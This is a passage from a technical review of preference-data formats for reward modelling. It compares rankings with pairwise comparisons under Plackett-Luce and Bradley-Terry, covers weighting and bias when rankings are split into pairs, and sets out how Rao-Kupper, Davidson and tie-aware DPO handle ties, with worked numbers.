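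These differences are constant factors. Hajek and colleagues also show that, when items are assigned at random, the amount of reading needed for a reliable estimate grows in nearly the same way for joint estimates, split rankings and a method that discards most of the pairs. That method keeps only pairs with no response in common, such as A against B and C against D. Those pairs are independent under Plackett-Luce, but a ranking of four then yields only 2 comparisons instead of 3.83.

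The calculation so far assumes that people judge as carefully when they rank as when they compare two responses. If ranking instead multiplies the noise in each impression by s, the effect is the same as dividing all the score differences by s, and the information is divided by s². A ranking of four loses its advantage when s² = 1.92, which means its judgments are 1.38 times as noisy. For two responses whose scores differ by 1, that lowers the chance of ordering them correctly from 73% to 67%. A ranking of nine keeps its advantage until its judgments are 1.66 times as noisy, when the chance is 65%. Splitting lowers the two limits to 1.34 and 1.55. Annotation experiments would need to test whether people stay within these limits.

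Annotators also spend time deciding, so their total time may not be proportional to how much they read. Ranking four responses is a more efficient use of time than comparing separate pairs if it takes less than 3.83 times as long as one comparison.

Ranking a larger set has a greater advantage over comparing pairs when prompts are long. A ranking of four yields 3.3 times as much information per token as a pair at the text lengths of OpenAI's summary data, given earlier, and 2.0 times as much in Meta's chats, where the prompts are short.

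The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's 2019 format, in which labelers only picked the best of four responses. If the prompt is ignored, this choice gives as much information as 1.5 comparisons but takes as much reading as two, so separate pairs would have been better. With the prompt included, the choice gives 1.3 times as much information per token as a pair at the lengths of the summary data, which supports the researchers' argument for having labelers read a long prompt once for several responses. At the lengths of Meta's chats, it gives only 0.8 times as much. Asking the labelers to rank the other three responses too would have more than doubled the information without adding text to read, though it would have taken more thought.

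### Which pairs to keep, and how to weight them

Splitting full rankings into pairs treats overlapping pairs as independent, but the estimated scores still approach the true scores as rankings accumulate. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proved this property, called consistency, for a method that uses all the implied pairs. Han and Xu proved it for the loss that treats each pair as a Bradley-Terry comparison. Both results hold because Plackett-Luce gives each pair in a ranking its correct Bradley-Terry probability. Overlap makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them.

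In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, Azari Soufiani and colleagues' method matched the joint estimate on squared error and was usually slightly better at recovering the order. The joint estimate did better on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, but that test favoured it. The researchers had no true scores, so they used the joint estimate from all 5,000 rankings in their place.

Keeping only some of the pairs from a ranking can introduce bias. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives the exact condition for avoiding this under the Plackett-Luce model. For each position in the ranking, one must either keep the pairs between that response and every response ranked below it, all with the same weight, or keep none of them. Using all pairs satisfies the condition, as does comparing only the top response with each of the others.

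Keeping only certain pairs from each ranking can bias the win rates, and collecting more rankings does not correct the bias. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, A should beat C 88% of the time. If a developer keeps only neighbouring pairs, A beats C in 81% of the remaining cases, because the most common order, ABC, puts B between them and is not counted. If the developer keeps only the best and worst response of each ranking, the figure rises to 95%, because A and C are compared only when they finish at opposite ends.

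Incomplete rankings create a similar problem. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, warn that weighting every implied pair equally can give inconsistent estimates when annotators reveal only part of their order. For example, if annotators name only the worst of A, B and C, each answer implies that the other two responses beat the one named. In the implied pairs of A and C, A wins 93% of the time, but the correct figure is 88%. Asking for the best response instead gives 88%, so the two questions need different treatment.

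The weights also matter when a dataset mixes rankings of different lengths. InstructGPT's averaging gave a ranking of nine the same overall weight as a ranking of four, but after splitting, the longer ranking carries three times as much information (10.8 against 3.6). If half the prompts had four responses and half had nine, all equally good, equal weights would waste a quarter of the information available from the split pairs, which is more than splitting itself loses. Hajek and colleagues weight each pair by 1/(N − 1), which would waste less than 2% in this example. A joint ranking loss automatically weights rankings of different lengths correctly if the developer sums the terms instead of averaging them. InstructGPT's equal weights would be easier to defend if its labelers ranked nine responses much less reliably than four.

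Splitting a ranking into pairs also makes standard errors too small if the software treats the pairs as independent. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs but is worth only 10.8 independent comparisons, so the reported standard errors will be too small by a factor of 1.8. For rankings of four, the factor is 1.3.

Correct standard errors take less computation for split rankings than for joint estimates. Han and Xu's formula for the split method involves at most three responses at a time, while their formula for the joint method goes through every possible order. With eight responses, the joint calculation takes 720 times as much work, and they abandoned it for data on races with 14 horses. The training loss is still quick to compute, because it needs only one short sum for each place in the ranking.

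### Joint and split losses for reward models

The calculations above estimate a separate score for each response. Zhu and colleagues instead analysed a simplified model in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, as when a developer freezes a language model and trains only its last layer. They assume that the weights are the same for all prompts and that annotators rank responses according to the Plackett-Luce model.

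In this setting, the researchers prove that the joint and split methods both converge on the true weights, and that the joint method has the lower variance in large samples. This follows from a general property of maximum likelihood, which makes the best possible use of large samples when its model is correct. The split loss multiplies the probabilities of overlapping pairs as if they were independent, so it is not the true likelihood. The exchange rates in the table carry over to this setting if the responses are equally good and the developer generates them in the same way for both formats. (The paper's printed formula for the joint method's information omits a factor of 1/2 that appears in its proof. Using the formula as printed would double the apparent value of a ranking.)

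Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with three features, drawing the features and the true weights at random. They gave both methods between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both methods' errors shrank with more rankings, but the joint method's error was smaller, and its lead was larger with nine responses than with four, as in the table. The responses differed in quality, so the joint method's advantage doesn't depend on their being equally good. However, the simulated annotators followed Plackett-Luce exactly, so the experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show how the two methods would compare on human rankings.

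### A bound that gets worse with longer rankings

One result in the same paper seems to contradict all this. Besides the large-sample variances, Zhu and colleagues prove upper limits on the error for a finite number of rankings n. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the limit for the joint method is proportional to

N² × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The limit for the split method has no factor of N². Read literally, the joint method's guarantee is five times weaker for rankings of nine than for rankings of four, even though the longer rankings contain more information.

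The cause lies in the proof, which bounds the error by dividing the noise in the loss's slope at the true weights by the loss's curvature. The curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the truth. Longer rankings increase both, because each additional choice adds some noise and some curvature. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the slope divided by the square of the curvature. For the joint method, the variance of the slope equals the curvature, so the variance of the estimate falls as the curvature grows.

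In Zhu and colleagues' proof for whole rankings, the noise term grows with N, but the minimum curvature is the same for every N. The bound therefore accounts for the noise from each additional choice but not for the information it adds. For the method that splits each ranking into pairs, the proof counts the curvature from all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which cancels the growth in noise.

Comparing the two limits doesn't show which method has the smaller error, because either error may be far below its limit. Zhu and colleagues say that the dependence on N is probably loose and they were mainly interested in small N, because people struggle to compare many items. Lee, Yi and Oh have since proved a bound that can improve with longer rankings, according to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026).

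### When more comparisons do not help

Zhu and colleagues also show that collecting more comparisons may not help if they cover the responses unevenly. In their example, four possible responses have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All comparisons but one are between the first two responses, and the other is between the second and the third. In that one comparison, there is a 27% chance that the annotator prefers the worse response. If that happens, the fitted model gives a positive weight to a feature that makes responses worse. Further comparisons of the first two responses can't correct the mistake, because both have the feature. A system that returns the highest-scoring response will then choose one of the two worst. The average loss of reward stays above 0.1 however many comparisons the annotators make.

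The researchers address this by scoring each response at the low end of its confidence range, which penalises responses whose features the data barely cover. The loss of reward then shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. They see InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model as a practical version of this method. Rankings don't remove the problem, since even a long ranking can leave a feature untested.

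The 2.74-fold advantage of ranking nine responses assumes that rankings and pairs cover the relevant features equally well. But nine answers to one coding question may differ in many features that matter for code without differing in any that matter for poems. Pairs cover more prompts for the same amount of reading, so they are less likely to miss relevant features. This lends some support to Meta's preference for more prompts.

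## When larger rankings help and when the model behind them fails

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a guarantee that gets stronger as rankings get longer, unlike that of Zhu and colleagues. Their proof still assumes that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, which real annotators probably violate in several ways. Some of these violations hurt rankings more than pairs, but one gives rankings an advantage unrelated to precision.

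### A guarantee that improves with longer rankings

Lee and colleagues studied a system that chooses which responses an annotator ranks. In each of T rounds, it receives a random prompt and selects up to N of the available responses. As in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. After the last round, the system picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt, and the researchers measure how much reward it loses compared with always picking the best response. They compare their result with three earlier papers, whose error bounds all grow with N² or N³.

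Their algorithm, M-AUPO, looks for the set of responses with the highest average uncertainty. In the version that splits rankings, the uncertainty of a pair is

p(1 − p) × (distance between the two responses' features)²,

where p is the estimated chance that the first response wins. Features that earlier rankings have barely tested count for more in the distance. The algorithm adds up the uncertainty of all pairs in the set and divides by the number of responses.

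Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm starts with the most uncertain pair and adds one response at a time. Suppose the pair A and B has an uncertainty of 1, an average of 1/2 per response. If C's pairs with A and B have uncertainties of 0.6 each, the average rises to 2.2/3 = 0.73, and the algorithm adds C. If C is so clearly worse that those uncertainties are only 0.2 each, the average would fall to 0.47, so the algorithm leaves C out. The annotator then ranks the set, and the system updates its feature weights and its record of what is still uncertain.

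After T rankings of N responses, the loss of reward is at most about d/√(TN), leaving out constants, logarithms and a second term. Doubling the length of the rankings therefore lowers this limit as much as doubling their number. The researchers also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about d/(N√T). The two limits differ by a factor of √N, which is 3 for rankings of nine. The Fisher information in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to N, which is consistent with the first limit, so the second is probably too low.

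TN is also the total number of responses that annotators read. With the earlier budget of 7,200 responses, the guarantee is therefore the same for 3,600 pairs as for 800 rankings of nine. The theorem shows that a long ranking is more informative than a short one, but does not show that it is more informative per response read. This kind of bound ignores constant factors, such as the 2.74-fold advantage calculated earlier.

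The second term shrinks faster as T grows, but it starts out much larger. For the joint ranking loss it is d²N⁴e^(6B)/T, where B limits the size of the feature weights. With five features, rankings of four, B = 1 and all constants set to 1, this term exceeds the first until annotators have made about a trillion rankings. Splitting the rankings into pairs removes the N⁴ and lowers that number to 16 million. The theorem describes what happens when T is very large, so evidence for datasets of realistic size has to come from experiments.

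Lee and colleagues first simulated 200 rounds with five features and 100 available responses per prompt. The loss of reward fell as the maximum set size rose from 2 to 10. With sets of five, M-AUPO's final loss of reward was 0.04 using the joint ranking loss and 0.02 using splitting, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for randomly chosen sets. Splitting was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds for 200 rounds with sets of ten, compared with 6.9 seconds for the joint version.

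This result may not contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that the joint method has lower variance, because the two versions differed in more than the loss. The joint version must average over possible rankings to choose its sets, and it estimated that average from only five samples, which the researchers blame for its weaker result. The split version also adjusted its weights ten times for each ranking of five responses, while the joint version made four useful adjustments. The difference may also be partly noise. One competing method always showed two responses, which makes the two losses identical, yet its results under them differed by 0.01.

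The second experiment used 5,000 prompts from Nectar and 5,000 from TREC-DL, a collection of search queries with 100 candidate answers each. A reward model supplied the true scores behind the rankings, so no people ranked the responses. Over 20,000 rounds, larger sets again led to smaller losses. But every set size got the same number of rounds, so sets of seven used 3.5 times as many responses as pairs.

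### Near-duplicate responses

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how near-duplicates break Luce's choice axiom, under which a new response leaves the odds between two others unchanged. The paper's example can be applied to the responses about the sky. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the plain explanation A and 40% prefer the poem D. If the options also include A′, which is A with a few words changed, those who like explanations choose between A and A′ at random. A and A′ then each win 30% of best-only choices, and D wins 40%. A reward model fitted to these choices scores D highest, although most people prefer either explanation to the poem.

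Full rankings avoid this reversal, but the joint loss makes a different error. Whenever A or A′ comes first, the other one always beats D for second place, and the joint loss treats this as fresh evidence against D. If annotators order A and A′ at random, one can solve for the scores that each method would reach with unlimited data:

| Feedback and loss | Fitted chance that A beats D (truth: 60%) | Support that explanations need to outscore the poem |
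|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison of A and D | 60% | 50% |
| Best-only choice among A, A′ and D | 43% | 67% |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 60% | 50% |
| Full ranking, joint loss | 67% | 44% |

With the joint loss, near-duplicates can score higher than a response that most people prefer. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives the right answer here because adding A′, a near-duplicate of A, doesn't change how anyone orders A and D.

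Xu and colleagues confirmed the best-only failure with a real reward model. They collected answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, whose answers were usually brief, and GPT-4, whose answers were more detailed. GPT-4 also acted as the annotator, with instructions that made it pick a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted the choice in about 70% of test pairs when trained on 800 pairs, but did worse than chance when trained on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since three near-duplicates need 75% support to outscore a single rival. The experiment used only one prompt, but the same problem could have affected OpenAI's 2019 project, where labelers picked the best of four texts that were often very similar.

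### Are pairs within a ranking independent?

Under Plackett-Luce, comparisons that share no response are independent. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this property in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to reduce the number of questions. To compare A with B, a system could put four copies of each into one ranking of eight and treat the result as four independent comparisons. In theory, this reduces the number of questions by a factor roughly proportional to N.

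The paper warns that the saving might be an artifact of the model, since one person is unlikely to rank several copies of A and B independently. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the model gives only a 29% chance that all four comparisons agree. Someone who recognised the copies would almost always give the same answer four times, so the ranking would contain only one independent judgment.

Comparisons within a ranking are not fully independent when the annotator's tastes affect several of them. An annotator who likes short answers will favour the shorter response in every pair. A ranking of nine responses can be split into four pairs that share no responses. If the outcomes of all four depend partly on how much the annotator values brevity, and have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they provide only as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 2.1 independent comparisons. Pairs collected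 separately have the same weakness if one person judges them all, but a project can give them to different people.

### Noise at the lower ranks

Economists and marketing researchers have applied the same model to consumers' rankings of products, calling it the rank-ordered or exploded logit. The manual for Stata, a statistics program, lists Plackett-Luce as another name for it. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* traces its use in marketing to 1978 and in economics to 1981. In *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, Hausman and Ruud (1987) asked whether the top and bottom of a ranking are equally reliable.

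One can test whether the Plackett-Luce model holds by estimating the scores twice, once from first choices alone and once from whole rankings. If it does, the two estimates should differ only by chance. If people are less certain about the options they like less, lower choices will imply smaller differences between scores than first choices do. Researchers have often found this pattern, and they usually attribute it to the fatigue of ranking many items.

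Yet the pattern can appear even if people judge every response equally carefully. Plackett-Luce assumes Gumbel noise, which is skewed. If the noise is instead symmetric, as in a normal distribution, and three responses are almost equally good, second choices will imply score differences only two thirds as large as those from first choices. A failed test therefore shows that the model is wrong, but not that annotators were careless at the bottom of the list.

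Noisy lower ranks do more harm to a joint ranking loss than to one that splits each ranking into pairs. In an extreme case, responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators pick the best one as the model predicts but order the other two at random. With unlimited data, fitting only the first choices recovers the correct scores, while splitting the full rankings into pairs gives about 1.3, 0.3 and 0, and the joint loss gives about 1.1, 0.2 and 0. The joint method's lower variance is therefore worth having only if the lower ranks are about as reliable as the model assumes.

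A developer can allow for more noise at lower ranks or leave those ranks out. A full ranking of four equally good responses is equivalent to 3.83 comparisons, and keeping only the first two choices retains the equivalent of 2.83.

### Near-certain preferences

A reward model often has to predict the result of a comparison that no annotator has made. Under Bradley-Terry, it can do so through a third response by multiplying odds. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this is fragile when preferences are nearly certain. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. The odds that A beats B are (0.99/0.01) × (0.02/0.98) = 2.02, or a 67% chance. If training leaves the first figure at 98.01% instead, the prediction falls to 50%. At 99.99%, it rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its own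 formula gives 99.5%.)

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) recommends comparing responses of similar quality. If p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other, the error in their score difference is roughly the error in p divided by p(1 − p). The same error in p therefore produces a score error about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%. The paper also notes that a reward model used only to pick the best response has to order responses correctly but doesn't need accurate probabilities.

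Xu and Kankanhalli prove that Plackett-Luce is less fragile than Bradley-Terry for rankings of three or more. They measure the share of possible input probabilities at which a prediction changes much faster than its input. With the threshold set at twice as fast, that share is 7.4% for Bradley-Terry and below 4.2% for Plackett-Luce, where it shrinks further as rankings get longer. But the Bradley-Terry figure is for the chance that one response beats another, while the Plackett-Luce figure is for the chance of an entire ranking, which is usually small and has less room to change. Given the same scores, both models predict the same result for any pair, so the theorem doesn't show that training on rankings makes pairwise predictions less fragile. A ranking of A, B and C would still help because it compares A with B directly.

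The researchers used only pairs in their experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, the second's share of wins over the third varied from 0 to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preference from near 0 to near 1. Some of these jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them. The researchers suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training could be the cause.

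### When one score cannot describe the annotators

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model produces scores even when annotators disagree in ways that no single set of scores can capture. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the fitted model is the one whose predicted win rates come closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer collected as well as on what people prefer.

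*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which adding a third response reverses the learned preference between two others. Half the annotators give responses X and Y true scores of 6 and 1, and the other half give them 3 and 9. Y wins 50.2% of direct comparisons. When a response Z that everyone scores at 2 is added, X beats it 86% of the time and Y beats it 63% of the time. DPO trained equally on all three pairs then ranks X above Y, although no annotator's scores for X or Y have changed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation of RLHF. Pairwise comparison alone therefore doesn't remove the influence of a third response, and neither does ranking, because the choice of responses in each set determines which pairs enter the data.

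Rankings can reveal disagreements between annotators that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each person makes only one comparison, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. Full rankings distinguish the two groups from random answers because B never comes first. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for three-way preferences because pairs can't identify such hidden differences.

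Besides collecting the rankings, a developer needs a model that allows for several orderings. A joint ranking loss with one score per response would give B a 59% chance of beating either rival, when the true figure is 50%.

A mixture of several internally consistent orderings can also describe the preferences of AI judges. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each option had a single score and answers varied only through independent noise, then whenever A usually beat B and B usually beat C, A would beat C at least as often as A beat B and at least as often as B beat C. The models' answers broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options were held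 fixed. A mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ordering did.

These orderings don't necessarily represent different values. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took the equivalent of almost five orderings, even though only one ordering is correct. The estimate for human answers to the moral dilemmas was about 2.6.

Even a mixture model can't recover information that the annotation format didn't collect. If 60% of anonymous answers favour A, it may be that 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% guess because they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that forced choices between two responses can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same annotators again shows how much of the disagreement is stable, and letting them abstain shows how many had no clear preference. Identifying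 both quantities requires both changes to the format.

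## How ties are offered, modelled and interpreted

Letting annotators choose a tie shows how often they have no clear preference, which a forced choice hides. But a tie can mean that both responses are good, that both are bad, or that each is better in its own way. Developers also have to decide how to handle ties, because the Bradley-Terry model only allows for a win or a loss. For the same judgments, one common method can give a difference in scores more than twice as large as another.

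### Answer formats for a pair

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Which response is better | Whether the annotator had a preference |
| A, B or tie | Also the absence of a preference | The reason for the tie |
| A, B, both good or both bad | Also whether tied responses are acceptable | Whether the winner of an untied pair is acceptable |
| Graded strength, with a tie in the middle | Direction and strength | Whether either response is acceptable |
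| Graded strength, without a tie | Direction and strength | The line between a small preference and a guess |

Developers force AI judges, as well as people, to pick a winner. In *CARE* (2026), a study of how to combine the verdicts of AI judges, the judge answers on a scale from 0 to 6 that omits 3, which would mean a tie. The judge must call one response slightly better even when the two are very close, so its "slightly better" answers will include both small real differences and guesses.

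A single tie option can mean either that two responses are equally good or that the judge can't decide between them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instructs the judge to give the same answer in both cases. One way to distinguish them is to improve one response slightly. If two explanations of the sky are exactly equal, correcting a typo in one should make it the better one. But an annotator who can't choose between the accurate, long-winded explanation B and the charming poem D probably still can't after someone corrects a typo in B.

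*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives these two situations separate answers, "indifferent" and "incomparable". Its model scores each option on several objectives. The chance of "incomparable" grows when one option leads on some objectives and trails on others. Suppose B beats D by 2 points on accuracy and loses by 2 on charm. With simple settings for the model's other parameters, the chance of "incomparable" is 78% and the chance of "indifferent" is 13%. If the two responses match on both objectives, these chances become 17% and 48%. A model with one overall score per response would give a difference of zero in both cases and predict the same chance of a tie.

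This extra detail makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want has a convex loss, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. They note that projects usually discard the answers of people who can't choose, even though those answers show where objectives conflict.

Arena gives its users four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Within pairs of models whose versions had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner also stayed flat.

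The researchers attribute the rise to higher standards among users. The rise persisted when they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of prompts, and it also appeared when they compared each voter's choices only with that same voter's choices at other times. How often users choose "both are bad" therefore depends on what they expect from AI at the time, whereas the rate of ties in this data did not drift.

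Merging the two answers would make unchanged models look closer in strength over time. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and all other votes count as half a win for each model. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 64% to 50%, roughly the decline on Arena in 2024, the stronger model's win rate falls from 61% to 58%.

A graded scale with a tie option in the middle can still fail to show whether either response is acceptable. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025), an AI judge chooses between "significantly better", "slightly better" and "Tie, relatively the same", and its instructions forbid it to say that both or neither are good. Judges also differ in how often they declare ties. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people declared ties in 14% to 18%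 of comparisons, while one AI judge did so in more than 60% under some instructions.

### Ties in a ranking

A ranking can contain ties if annotators may put several responses on the same level. This increases the number of possible rankings from 6 to 13 for three responses and from 24 to 75 for four.

A ranking forces ties to be consistent. If response A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. Separate pairwise comparisons don't have this constraint, and differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Suppose annotators notice a difference in quality only when it exceeds 1 point, and A, B and C have qualities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0. In pairwise comparisons, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. No ranking can record all three results, so the annotator must either rank one of two seemingly equal responses above the other or tie two that seem different.

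Splitting a ranking into pairs makes ties easy to handle, since a developer can treat each tied pair like any other tie. InstructGPT's developers dropped tied pairs. Ties are harder to handle with a joint ranking loss because Plackett-Luce only gives probabilities for strict orders. One solution is to add the probabilities of all strict orders consistent with the annotator's ranking. Suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the annotator puts A first, ties B and C, and puts D last. The orders ABCD and ACBD have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.14, so the tied ranking has a probability of 0.45. This method treats the order of B and C as unknown and does not use the tie as evidence that they are equally good.

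### Dropping, halving or modelling ties

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B. Forty prefer A, ten prefer B and fifty declare a tie. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 80% of the remaining comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry score is log(40/10) = 1.39 higher than B's. If each tie counts as half a win for each response, A has 65 wins out of 100, and its score is log(65/35) = 0.62 higher than B's.

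According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Arena counted a tie as both a win and a loss, each with a weight of 1, and gave every other vote a weight of 2.

Forcing annotators to choose has the same effect, on average, as counting each tie as half a win for each response. If fifty annotators have no preference and choose at random, about 25 will pick each response. A dataset without ties may therefore contain many random choices that nobody can distinguish from real preferences.

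The remaining option is a model that gives ties a probability of their own. The two standard ones are extensions of Bradley-Terry. Let s_i = exp(r_i) be the strength of response i. The model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + ν s_j)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) s_i s_j / [(s_i + ν s_j)(s_j + ν s_i)].

In the Rao-Kupper model, annotators perceive the difference between two responses with some noise and declare a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. The parameter ν is the exponential of that threshold. When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model becomes Bradley-Terry.

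Davidson's model, from 1970, is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j))

P(tie) = ν√(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + ν√(s_i s_j)).

Davidson wanted to preserve Luce's choice axiom, so his model keeps the odds of a win against a loss at s_i / s_j, as in Bradley-Terry. The probability of a tie is ν times the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. Setting ν = 0 rules out ties and gives Bradley-Terry.

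With ν = 2 in the Rao-Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's, a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely when two responses are equally strong. Suppose instead that A is four times as strong as B. In the Rao-Kupper model, A wins with probability 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.667 and loses with probability 1 / (1 + 8) = 0.111, which leaves 0.222 for a tie. In Davidson's model, the denominator is 4 + 1 + √4 = 7, so A wins with probability 4/7 = 0.571, loses with probability 1/7 = 0.143 and ties with probability 2/7 = 0.286.

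| Strength of A relative to B | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | Rao-Kupper, ν = 2 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 4 | Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

The true difference in scores in the last two rows is log(4) = 1.39. Whether the simpler treatments recover it depends on how annotators decide to declare a tie:

| Treatment | Estimate if annotators follow Rao-Kupper | Estimate if annotators follow Davidson |
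|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1.79 | 1.39 |
| Half a win each | 1.25 | 0.92 |

Dropping ties gives the correct difference in strength between two items under Davidson's model. Under the Rao-Kupper model it exaggerates the difference, because the threshold turns a larger share of the weaker item's wins into ties than of the stronger item's. Counting each tie as half a win for each item understates the difference under both models.

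Papers scale Davidson's parameter ν differently. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses the form above, while *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces ν with 2ν. With ν = 1, equal responses therefore tie a third of the time in the first paper and half the time in the second.

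One tie parameter may not be enough for a large collection of language models. When Ameli and colleagues fitted both standard models of ties to Arena's votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary with the pair of language models being compared made these errors about a hundred times smaller. Adding parameters to a model never worsens its best fit to the same data, so tests on new votes are more informative. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that a correction with four to six parameters predicted held-out Arena votes better, mostly because it modelled ties, but it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

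### Training a language model on ties

DPO requires a winner for every pair. If the dataset labels one of two equally good responses as the winner, training keeps widening the gap between their implied rewards. A version of DPO that allows for ties replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson probability. Its loss for a tied pair is smallest when the model's implied rewards for the two responses are equal.

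For example, suppose the language model's reward for one of two tied responses is already 1 point higher than for the other. If the dataset labels that response the winner, ordinary DPO pushes the rewards further apart with a weight of 0.27. The Rao-Kupper version with ν = 3 pulls them together with a weight of 0.37.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both versions on translation and summarisation. They had no human tie labels, so they constructed tied pairs. For translation, they used a language model to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations became a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became a tied pair. For summarisation, they trained a model with DPO on human comparisons, then used it to find, for each prompt, the pair with the smallest difference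 in implied reward. They treated these pairs, about 14,000 or 15% of the data, as ties, although people had originally picked a winner in each.

The table gives the best result for each method across several settings of β, the strength of the penalty on KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point. A reward model judged the summaries against human-written ones. The table omits one translation run because that run scored well on BLEURT by producing translations three times too long.

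| Training method | Chinese-English translation, BLEURT | Drift | Summaries, win rate | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, ties labelled as wins | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse, which supports the common practice of discarding them. In translation, the versions that modelled ties avoided this drop and matched DPO's best score with less than half the drift. On summaries, they also had an advantage in drift. They won 68% of comparisons at a drift of about 12.5, while ordinary DPO on clear pairs won 64% at a drift of 10 and 63% at a drift of 27. Each win rate comes from only 256 summaries and has a standard error of about 3 points, so these differences are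 uncertain.

Ties reduce drift because each tied pair trains the model to keep the ratio between the two responses' probabilities as it was before training. The ideal DPO model does this when annotators are equally likely to prefer either response. The effect was strongest in translation, where half of the pairs were ties.

The models trained on ties were also better at recognising them. On translation pairs not used in training, with β at 0.1, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87% of clear preferences but only 33% of ties. The Rao-Kupper version identified 75% of clear preferences and 72% of ties. Ordinary DPO tended to give a near-certain preference between two almost equally good translations. BLEURT was used to define the ties in both training and testing, so the result shows only that the model learned BLEURT's criterion for a tie, which may differ from a human annotator's.

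As a check on the summaries, the researchers reversed the winner and loser in every tied pair and repeated the ordinary DPO training. The win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference well within random variation, so the model had apparently learned little from the original human choices on these pairs.

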